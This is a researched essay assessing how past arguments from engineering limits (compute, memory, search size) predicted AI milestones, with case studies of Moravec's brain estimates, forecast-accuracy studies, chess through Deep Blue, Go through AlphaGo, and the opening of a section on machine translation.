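# How well past arguments from present engineering limits have predicted AI capability

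## What is an argument from present engineering limits, and how can one be scored?

An argument from present engineering limits, or constraint argument, is an argument that AI cannot do something, or cannot do it before some date, because a resource it needs is too scarce or expensive. The resource may be computing power, memory, data, money or electricity. Since the 1950s, experts have argued on these grounds that machines could not play strong chess or Go, translate well or recognise images. More recently, they have argued that large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions) could not run on phones and laptops. People use the same reasoning in AI safety and regulation. Some argue that governments can control advanced AI because it needs large data centres, and some developers argue that a model is safe because it cannot yet do a given kind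 of harm. How far to trust such arguments depends partly on how the older ones turned out.

Nearly all of these arguments use a few technical terms. Compute is the computing power a task uses, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions or multiplications. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters on data, and inference is running the finished model. Training a large model takes far more compute than getting one answer from it, so a compute shortage that stops a laboratory from training a model need not stop anyone from running it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the compute, data and parameters used. People use scaling laws to estimate the resources a better model would need, but the estimates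 hold only for the kind of model used to fit the formula.

### A million-fold gap in 1976

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an unusually explicit argument from present engineering limits in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He argued that AI research was making disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times less powerful than the nervous system of an intelligent animal, and that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

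Moravec based the estimate on human eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and the eye handles about ten images a second, so Moravec treated the visual system as receiving ten images of a million pixels each every second. The visual cortex is roughly a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges, which suggests a thousand operations on each image, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the mainframe on which Moravec worked, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, making it 1.6 million times slower than human vision. Moravec cut this factor to about 100,000, reasoning that a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every image.

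### The parts of the argument

Every constraint argument concerns a task and rests on a method assumption, which is an idea, often unstated, of how a machine would do the task. Moravec's task was human-level intelligence, and sight was the part he could measure. He assumed that a machine would need to do about as much computation as the nervous system, and that the cortex computes as intensively as the better-understood retina. The requirement, which is the amount of the resource that the task would need, follows from the method assumption. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his first estimate for the whole brain was a trillion operations a second. The present supply was a million operations a second, the speed of the computers that AI laboratories then had. The supply was growing, since the price of a transistor had fallen 100-fold every decade. His conclusion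 was a date about ten years away, given a few billion dollars and an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Other constraint arguments conclude that a machine will never do the task.

The estimated requirement is only as accurate as the assumption about which method will be used. If somebody finds a way to do the task with a thousandth of the work, the requirement falls a thousandfold, even if every measurement of the present supply was correct.

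The word "cannot" also covers different kinds of limits. Some come from physical law. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the example of the conservation of energy, which rules out every perpetual-motion machine, whatever the budget. An engineering limit depends on what present machines can do, and a cost limit depends on what anyone will pay. Moravec's gap was largely a cost limit, because Intel was already making a computer on a chip and he thought it might be possible to wire a million of them together. Sometimes nobody could do the task at any price, because nobody knows how.

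The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, objected that the obstacle was missing knowledge. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers might do it if somebody programmed them well enough. He also argued that if speed were the only obstacle, a slow computer should be able to do the job slowly, which amounts to a test. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one large picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and the newer KL-10 could do it in 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision were known, then, someone could have demonstrated it at once, one picture at a time. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most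 AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this "simply false".

It is a good test, though I would not call it decisive, because researchers find methods by trying things out.

Moravec's essay had made the same point, that more computing power would let people run experiments to compare schemes that were then impractical. Someone who waits nine hours for each picture will try few ideas, so a shortage of compute can look like a shortage of knowledge.

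Armstrong and Sotala call the two cases "grind" and "insight". People forecast grind fairly well, because it is known work that money and effort will finish, but they forecast insight badly. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics.

Both kinds of limit can hold at once. In 1963, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that the brain had about ten billion neurons, while the simulated nerve nets of the day had at most a few thousand (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). He added that even if researchers had ten billion circuit elements, they would not know how to connect them.

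### How long a gap lasts

When the requirement and the supply are both numbers, simple arithmetic turns a gap into a date. Call the requirement R and the supply A. Suppose that the supply grows by a factor g each year, and that the requirement shrinks by a factor r each year because people find methods that do the same task with less. (Where the resource is compute, this is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.) After T years the supply is A × g^T and the requirement is R / r^T. The two meet when (g × r)^T equals R/A, which gives

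T = ln(R/A) / ln(g × r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If g × r is 1 or less, a gap never closes. For a million-fold gap the results are these:

| What happens each year | g × r | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Supply grows 1.4-fold and nothing else changes | 1.4 | about 41 |
| The requirement also falls 3-fold | 4.2 | under 10 |
| Spending also triples, which multiplies the supply | 12.6 | about 5.5 |

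The rates are illustrative, not measured, but they show why two people who agree on the size of a gap can disagree by decades about how long it will last. Someone who considers only hardware progress will expect it to last for most of a working life.

In the formula, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about seven years in the slowest case and eleven months in the fastest. An error in the growth rate can move it further. Moravec (1998) writes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. At those three speeds, a million-fold gap takes 40, 30 and 20 years to close. The requirement can also fall suddenly, because a new method can cut it a thousandfold in a year after a decade without change.

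Forecasts based on growth in computing supply also depend on whose supply is growing. While computers in general improved, the machines in AI and robotics laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second) for decades, getting cheaper instead of faster. Moravec's forecast of prices was fairly accurate, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would pay for an AI programme on the scale of Apollo. He put the price of a trillion operations a second at a few billion dollars in about 1984. If that price fell 100-fold a decade, it would be a few hundred thousand dollars twenty years later. In 2004, as Moravec reports, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about six million dollars and ran at over ten trillion operations a second, or roughly $600,000 per trillion.

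### Three questions for each argument

A person can be right about a shortage and wrong about what it prevents, so an argument from present limits needs a three-part score instead of a single verdict of true or false. The first part is whether the limit was real, meaning that the resource was as scarce as the arguer claimed and the assumed method did need that much of it. The second is whether the limit blocked the capability, or somebody reached the capability while the resource was still short. The third applies only if the arguer gave a date, and measures how many years off it was.

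The limit Moravec described was real, since his mainframe could not do even simple stereo vision in real time. It probably held back robotics too. Robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances fast when the computers available to robotics went from 1 MIPS around 1990 to 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s. Better programs may also have contributed, and we cannot separate the two effects from the timing alone. The ten-year forecast was wrong. In the mid-1980s AI laboratories were still using 1-MIPS machines, and Moravec's own forecast had moved to 2020 or 2030.

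The task in Moravec's forecast changed along with the date. He first forecast a trillion operations a second from a machine costing billions. By the 1990s, he was forecasting 100 trillion from a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030. Saying that his forecast slipped by more than forty years therefore compares predictions about two different tasks. Tasks also get vaguer or narrower when people retell forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala recommend reducing a grand claim to a version that evidence could refute, and they warn against doing this to weaken arguments one dislikes or strengthen those one favours.

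Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. Moravec's ten-year forecast assumed a huge budget, and many pessimistic forecasts hold only "on current trends". If the condition fails, events have not tested the forecast. A fair scorer records the condition and then asks whether the forecaster expected it to hold, because a warning about a trend that everybody expects to break is of little use.

Many pessimists give no date. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "the boundary may be near" for computers, and nobody can say how many years off he was. A later success can refute an undated "cannot", but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Optimists can be just as vague. Muehlhauser found that in 1977 McCarthy told a reporter AI would take "five to 500 years".

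A list of famous mistakes cannot supply a failure rate for arguments from engineering limits, because it leaves out the successes. People repeat the blunders because they are funny, but nobody collects the cases in which an engineer said that something would not work for ten years and was right. The famous quotations are also unreliable. Armstrong and Sotala's paper has as an epigraph a Boeing engineer's remark, about a plane that held ten people, that nobody would ever build a bigger one, but it gives no source. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors elsewhere in the article, including a reference to "Ronald Turing".

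Hindsight makes scoring harder. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) advises judging an old forecast only on what people knew at the time. The paper applies this rule to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field of AI and whose organisers expected significant advances from one summer's work. The organisers were the best experts of their time and their plan was careful, but people could still have noticed that it relied on an unstated assumption about computing resources. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected it to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

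### What studies of AI forecasts measured

Several researchers have graded large sets of AI forecasts, either dates for the arrival of human-level AI or the general predictions of well-known futurists. Most of the forecasters in their samples were optimists, and none of these researchers graded constraint arguments as a class. Their work therefore gives no success rate for claims that there is too little compute or memory, but parts of it are relevant to the premises of such claims.

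Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a time for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year. The predictions often differed by fifty years, and 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, is a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument, and several people, including Moravec, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error.

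When Armstrong regrouped the data for Grace's article, 54% of predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Each group contains few predictions. The clustering remains after the correction, which suggests that many forecasters chose dates more from habit than from calculation.

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala criticize forecasts that run "Moore's law, hence AI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and these forecasters expected AI once computers matched some property of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala object that the inference works only if no new insight is necessary, and that the forecasters often skipped that step. Their criticism is also useful for assessing constraint arguments, because a pessimist who says that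 AI must wait for the hardware assumes that no new insight will make the hardware unnecessary.

The 2014 case studies repeat the mistaken finding about experts, but their grading of the futurist Ray Kurzweil does not depend on it. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements about 2009 that Kurzweil had published in 1999. Of their 531 assessments, 27% rated a statement "true" and another 15% rated it "weakly true". Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, the continued exponential growth of computing, deserved more trust than his judgement. They found overconfidence in all the forecasters they studied, though five cases are few for a general rule.

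The software engineer Dan Luu graded futurists far more harshly. He gave Kurzweil 7% (4 correct out of 59), the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil's score is lower than the earlier 42% partly because Luu graded different predictions, taken from a list on Wikipedia, and partly because he counted near misses as misses. Luu also objects that most of the volunteers in the earlier exercise rated fewer than half of the statements, so adding up their votes does not give the share of predictions that came true. Both points seem fair, and they are reasons to be cautious about any single percentage for a forecaster's accuracy.

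Luu attributes many of the errors to the assumption that exponential growth would continue. The forecasters treated the growth rate, g, as fixed, when people who knew the semiconductor industry already expected trouble. In what Luu calls a quick informal look, pessimists did no better. Many made predictions too vague to grade, and others predicted collapses that never came. The best record in Luu's article belongs to the economist Bryan Caplan, who won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by taking the safe side against people with wild expectations. Large changes are rare in any short period, so a sceptic who says "not within five years" will often be right without understanding the limit.

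Muehlhauser, who calls his own study non-systematic, doubts that the forecasts he collected represent the field. About 70% of the individual forecasts he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the subjects of one interview series in 2011 and 2012. The 67 computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Of these, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, so they are the closest thing in the data to dated constraint arguments.

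## Were chess and Go out of reach because there are too many positions to search?

Chess and Go are clearer test cases than human-level AI, because the rules define the task and a match against the champion settles the result. They also prompted quantitative arguments from engineering limits. In both games, possible continuations multiply so quickly that no computer could examine them all, and for decades many people took this as a reason to expect humans to stay ahead.

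### What Shannon's number ruled out

The famous estimate that a chess game can go 10^120 ways comes from Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by White and one reply by Black give about a thousand possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one game every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move.

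The true figure is much larger than Shannon's "over 10^90" years. Since 10^120 microseconds is 10^114 seconds, and a year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the machine would need about 3 × 10^106 years. Shannon's conclusion holds with either figure, and even a computer a trillion times faster would need 3 × 10^94 years. Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every possible position, but dismissed it because it would need roughly 10^43 entries.

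Shannon concluded only that perfect chess was impractical. Merely legal chess was trivial, so he proposed aiming for a skilful game, perhaps as good as a strong human's. He also criticised an argument Edgar Allan Poe made in the 1830s about the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe argued that it must contain a person because it sometimes lost. It did contain a person, but Shannon called the reasoning a non sequitur because it assumes that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally.

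Citing 10^120 to show that a computer cannot beat the world champion is a similar mistake, because the champion does not search that many variations either. Shannon reports an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. In the example Shannon gives, the master considered 44 positions before moving.

### How a program gets by with less

A practical chess program looks ahead a limited number of half-moves, or plies (a ply is one move by one player), and then uses an evaluation function to estimate who stands better. Shannon's example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. The program then works backwards from the positions at the end of its search, assuming that it will pick the highest-scoring move on each of its turns and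 that the opponent will pick the lowest-scoring move on each of theirs.

Search and evaluation can partly replace each other. A program that could search to the end of every game would only need to recognise checkmates and draws, while one that evaluated positions perfectly would only need to look one half-move ahead. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) illustrates the second extreme with a joke by the master Richard Réti, who claimed to see only one move ahead, the best one. Real programs fall between these extremes, and how much computing they need depends on where they fall.

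Even a shallow search looked slow in 1950. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions. Evaluating them at one per microsecond, a speed Shannon considered very optimistic, would take more than 16 minutes. Because such a program would also play badly, Shannon recommended that programs discard most moves at once and follow up only the promising ones, as people do. Most chess programs were designed around this method until the late 1970s.

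A better way to save work is now called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has established that move A leaves it ahead. It turns to move B, and one of the first replies it examines lets the opponent force a draw. The program can stop examining B, because A is already better and the opponent's other replies can't make B any better. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon published a simple version in 1958, according to *Computer chess*, a history of the field (van den Herik, 2018). In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that the pruned search always gives the same value as the full one. How much work it saves depends on examining good moves first.

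Alpha-beta pruning can reduce the number of positions to search to about its square root if it examines the best moves first. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). If each position offers 38 moves, looking 12 half-moves ahead means examining 38^12 positions, or about 10^19. Pruning cuts this to about 4 billion, close to the exact square root of 3 billion. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, the full search would take about 1,600 years and the pruned search 20 seconds.

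The same rule reduces Shannon's billion positions to about 32,000, which his imaginary machine could have examined in a thirtieth of a second. His estimate of what a three-move search required was up to 30,000 times too high, for reasons unrelated to hardware.

### What extra depth was worth

In the 1970s, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University gave up on selecting moves the way people do and had their program, Chess 4.x, examine every legal move to a fixed depth. This approach became known as brute force. Hsu writes in IEEE Spectrum that they thought the program played like a keen club player, rated 1400 to 1600 on the US scale. After they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000.

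Programmers then found that each additional half-move of search added 200 to 300 rating points, enough for the stronger side to win about four games in five. Hsu and colleagues explain that with alpha-beta pruning, searching one more half-move means examining about six times as many positions. Making the computer six times faster therefore added at least 200 points, and people could estimate how much computing a program would need to play at champion level instead of arguing about whether chess required intuition.

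In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) attributes the rise of chess machines to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the move sequences they could explore. This allows a rough check of the rule that each extra half-move of search adds about 200 rating points. If each half-move multiplies the number of sequences by six, a ten-millionfold increase adds nine half-moves, or about 1,800 points. The world champion was rated about 2900 on the US scale, and a player rated 1,800 points lower is a weak beginner, so the rule roughly accounts for the machines' improvement over four decades.

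The rule relating search depth to rating worked less well near the top. In 1990 Deep Thought, built by Hsu and fellow graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, had a rating of 2552 and examined 750,000 positions a second, still fewer than the one million that Shannon had thought very optimistic. By that rule, gaining 350 points should have taken less than two more half-moves of search depth, and thus a machine about 23 times as fast. Its successor Deep Blue, with 480 custom chips, was about 270 times as fast. It looked 12 half-moves ahead in every line and 40 or more in selected ones, and in May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½.

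An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Simon, by then a Turing Award winner, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata doubted that speed explained the improvement. The machine's speed had only doubled between the matches, which let it search just a fraction of a half-move deeper. By the 200-point rule, a doubling adds about 80 points, but David Levy, an International Master who helped to arrange the first match, guessed that the 1996 machine was 150 to 200 points weaker than Kasparov. Simon and Munakata credited better chess knowledge, including a large library of openings and different evaluation weights for different kinds of position.

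That seems right for the final year, and it fits Hsu's account, in which better evaluation and more selective search added to the gains from searching deeper. Over the whole period, though, most of the improvement came from speed. Hsu thought Deep Blue judged a single position about as well as an average amateur.

A machine can also win a match without being the better player. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy says that Kasparov was still slightly stronger than Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov resigned the second game in a drawn position, and in the last game he played two well-known opening moves in the wrong order. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine's rating passed the best human's in 2006.

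### Who forecast the date

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which Simon delivered as a speech in November 1957, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. The forecast was thirty years too early. It included no estimate of how many positions a machine would have to examine to play at that level, so the critics who mocked it, including Dreyfus, who lost to a chess program in 1967, had no calculation to check.

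The most famous sceptic was Levy. At a party in Edinburgh in 1968 he beat John McCarthy at chess, and McCarthy replied that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, then Scottish champion, had recently won easily against one of the leading programs. He offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, which was more than half his annual salary of £895. The British AI researcher Donald Michie immediately asked to take half the bet. Others joined later, including the MIT researcher Seymour Papert, who would have preferred a five-year limit. The stakes reached £1,250.

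Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, running on a powerful mainframe, by 3½ to 1½. He exploited the program's limited search depth by checking for traps up to about seven half-moves deep and otherwise making quiet moves whose purpose would appear only beyond the depth the program could search. He lost one game, after deciding to try sharp tactical play. He won a second bet, for five more years, by easily beating the program Cray Blitz. In late 1989 Deep Thought beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

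The limit Levy had in mind, the difficulty of chess, held for 21 years, so his ten-year bet was a good one. He never claimed that computers would stay behind forever. When McCarthy paid up in 1978, he wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and was sorry that the progress had come from brute force.

Confidence in brute force also rose and fell. mclure's newsgroup post *John McCarthy and computer chess* (November 1981) reported that Ken Thompson, co-author of the chess machine Belle, thought the method might have reached its limit. Belle reached master level in 1983. A panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. De Groot argued in 1986 that it never would, because a champion needs intuition and nobody can program intuition.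 Kasparov answered "No way" in January 1988 when asked whether a computer would beat any grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) plotted the ratings that programs had achieved against strong humans over the years and drew the best-fitting straight line. By his later account, the line reached the world champion's level in 1997, which was the right year. But Phelps and Whitley's newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993) includes a summary of Levy and Monty Newborn's 1991 book that gives the year on the graph as 1994. The two dates may refer to different versions of the task, such as reaching the champion's rating and winning a match.

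The same book reported a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 computer chess championship in Edmonton. They predicted the year in which a program would defeat the human world champion. Their predictions are unusually easy to check, because the task was clear and a program achieved it only eight years later.

| Forecast | Made in | Year named | Distance from 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
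| Herbert Simon | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Levy's straight line | 1986 | 1997 or 1994 | exact, or 3 years too early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Survey, median answer | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Survey, mean answer (without "never") | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years too late |
| David Levy's own guess | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Robert Hyatt, author of Cray Blitz | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years too late |
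| Robert Hyatt again | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

Levy's guess was far less accurate than his graph, even though he made the guess three years later and knew the graph well. Before the 1997 match, he also doubted that IBM could improve its machine enough in time. He said that years of hearing people predict faster progress than actually came had conditioned him. Hyatt pushed his date back after working closely on how a program should judge whether an advanced pawn with no neighbours is strong or weak. The problem was hard, but Deep Blue won four years later without a general solution to problems of that kind. Both men's detailed knowledge of the obstacles seems to have made their forecasts worse.

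The three-part score for chess depends on the task being scored. For perfect play, Shannon's limit was real and did block the capability, though he gave no date. In 2018, van den Herik said the next milestone was still to find out whether perfect play leads to a win or a draw.

A shortage of computing power held back attempts to beat the world chess champion too, since programs became stronger with every increase in speed, but it delayed the win rather than preventing it. Part of the delay came from the software. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later program, would play at Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop processor that was on sale in 1994. With better software, a home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him using 480 special chips.

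### Why Go looked different

After Deep Blue won, sceptics pointed to Go instead. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but a player chooses among about 200 moves on average, compared with 35 in chess.

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) made this argument about Go two months after Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. Four half-moves lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Looking fourteen half-moves ahead in Go leaves about ten thousand trillion positions even after pruning, and a computer as fast as Deep Blue would take a year and a half to make a single move. A Taiwanese foundation had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion. The offer was due to expire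 in 2000, and Go programmers hoped the foundation would extend it by a century or two. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a keen Go player, told the newspaper that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer".

In 2002 the same newspaper reported that a computer would need about 30,000 years to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue could in chess in three seconds, according to a reader's quotation in mykej's *NYT Story On Go Programs And AI*, a Slashdot discussion. The figure seems to assume a search without pruning. If Go offers nine times as many choices as chess at each of 12 half-moves, the work grows by a factor of 9^12, and the three-second search would take about 27,000 years. With alpha-beta pruning, the factor at each half-move is only three (the square root of nine), and the search would take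 18 days. That is still much too slow for a game, but faster computers could plausibly close the gap within a couple of decades.

The newspaper's articles also made a better argument than the one about the number of moves. Even if a computer could finish the search, it would have no way to judge which of the resulting positions was good. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough answer. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group survives, and a player has to know which groups are "alive" (safe from capture) before counting anything. Strong players often see this at a glance, but they cannot explain how. Levy later wrote in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that experts would say one side had "better shape" but could not define the term for a programmer.

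van den Herik agrees that evaluation was the real difficulty and that many people wrongly blamed the size of the search. Programmers tried to write the knowledge in by hand. David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, gave his program The Many Faces of Go about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and these narrowed the choice to five or ten moves a turn. It was one of the strongest programs of its time, yet Hut thought that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat all of them in a few months. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and thought that a program would have to play "smart like a person".

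This pessimism was reasonable, given what programmers had tried, but it assumed that somebody would have to state the knowledge before a machine could use it. De Groot had made almost the same argument about chess, and it had failed eleven years later. Levy accepted the argument for Go. He had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and he later predicted that a program would reach world-champion level in about 2035.

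### A hardware sum for Go

Unlike nearly everyone else, Hsu forecast in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that engineers could build a world-champion Go machine within ten years using Deep Blue's brute-force method. The best Go programs still could not beat good amateurs at the time. He thought the Go programmers who belittled brute force resembled the chess experts of forty years earlier.

To shrink the search, he proposed adding null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used. The program passes its turn in the search, letting the opponent move twice in a row. If a shallow search shows that its position is still good, the line is almost certainly good and needs no deeper search. Applied repeatedly and combined with alpha-beta pruning, this technique reduces the effective number of choices per turn to about the fourth root of the actual number. For 200 possible moves, that is about 3.8, fewer than the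 six or so that Deep Blue faced in chess. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could then look 12 half-moves ahead in Go.

A Go program would still have to judge the final positions in its search. Hsu estimated that deciding whether one group of stones lives or dies takes a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A typical board has more than ten such groups, and because they affect one another, the search could in the worst case grow to a million to the tenth power positions. Hsu hoped to avoid this by storing the result for each group and recalculating it only when a nearby stone changed. If this worked, judging a position would take at most about a million times as much computation as in chess.

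Hsu then looked for a millionfold increase in speed. A single chip made with 2007 manufacturing technology could be more than 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue. Linking 480 such chips would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law a further 100. Multiplying these factors gives a millionfold increase, to more than 100 trillion positions a second. His gut feeling was that a trillion would be enough.

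Hsu reasoned from engineering limits to the opposite conclusion, that strong computer Go was within reach, and he openly stated which method he assumed. The weakest part of his argument was the storage scheme. A similar method had given no net gain in chess, because the bookkeeping slowed the program down as much as the shortcuts sped it up. Hsu gave reasons to expect better results in Go, where fights tend to stay in one part of the board, but nobody had shown that the scheme would work at full strength.

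### What AlphaGo did instead

Other researchers had already begun to avoid the evaluation problem. The French researcher Bruno Bouzy had a program play a position out to the end many times with random moves and count how often each side won. A finished game is much easier to score, so the program needs no theory of shape. In 2006 Rémi Coulom presented a way to steer the search with such random games, which other researchers helped refine into Monte Carlo tree search. Programs improved quickly, but van den Herik recalls that some observers still expected the final step to take two decades or more.

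AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks. The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016) describes how the networks first learned from millions of moves from past human games, then improved as the program played against itself. They learned to suggest promising moves and to estimate who was winning. No programmer had to define good shape, because the networks adjusted their parameters until their estimates fitted the results of games.

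Learned judgement made most of the search unnecessary. AlphaGo examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had, even though Go has a far larger game tree than chess, because it looked mainly at moves that its networks rated as plausible and could evaluate a position without searching far beyond it. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in the autumn of 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games, beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0.

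The computing had not gone away, however. AlphaGo did much of its work in training, before the match began, and a count of the positions it searched during a game leaves that out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper that AlphaGo needed millions of examples to learn patterns that people seem to learn from a few. Nobody ran the experiment, but training such networks on the computers of 1997 would probably have been too slow and expensive. A shortage of computing may therefore have held Go programs back after all, although by limiting what they could learn, which was not the shortage that people had calculated. (Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, later drew a general lesson from cases like these about the value of methods that use more computing.)

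After Lee's defeat, Hut wrote to the newspaper, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," and called the result stunning. Levy had already conceded in HuffPost after the match against Fan Hui, adding that at least he had not bet on it this time. He said he had not allowed for the possibility that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a brilliant games player, would decide to work on Go.

Levy's explanation is generous, but a forecaster could hardly have used it. His own forecasts suggest a more practical one. For chess, he extended a measured trend and was right or nearly right. For Go, he reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress because experts could not explain what they knew, and he was off by 19 years. Two forecasts by one person are little evidence, but the Go forecast depended on nobody finding another way to get the knowledge into the machine.

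The limit in Go was real for the method people had in mind. The tree was too large for a search like Deep Blue's, and hand-written evaluation was poor, so Fotland was right about brute force as programmers then knew it. The limit did not block the capability, because AlphaGo needed neither an exhaustive search nor a written definition of a good position. Hut's estimate of a hundred years ran to 2097, 81 years after AlphaGo's 2016 match with Lee. Levy's estimate was 2035, and Hsu's was no later than 2017.

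Hsu was therefore right about the date but wrong about the method. Nobody built his machine, so the match in Seoul did not test whether searching 100 trillion positions a second would have been enough.

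## Was good machine translation impossible without an encyclopedia in the machine?

Sceptics about machine translation assumed that a person would have to put knowledge into words before a machine could use it. Sceptics about Go assumed the same thing decades later, but it held up much longer for translation.

Research on machine translation owes much to a memorandum that Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation sent to some two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. Many words are ambiguous on their own, but Weaver argued that anyone who can see enough of the words on either side can tell which meaning is right. The practical question was how many words that takes, and Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation soon reported, encouragingly, that two on each side remove nearly as much ambiguity as the whole sentence.

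### Trillions of bits, or a machine that learns

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation himself, was the most persistent critic of fully automatic translation. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), he argued that no machine could translate accurately without human help in the foreseeable future, because nobody had a method for choosing between the meanings of a word. To choose well, the machine would need to know how often each pair or triple of words occurs together. German has more than a million words in use, so the pairs alone would probably number in the billions, and no linguist had tables of their frequencies. The alternative was a "learning" organ, which engineers could build only in rudimentary form.

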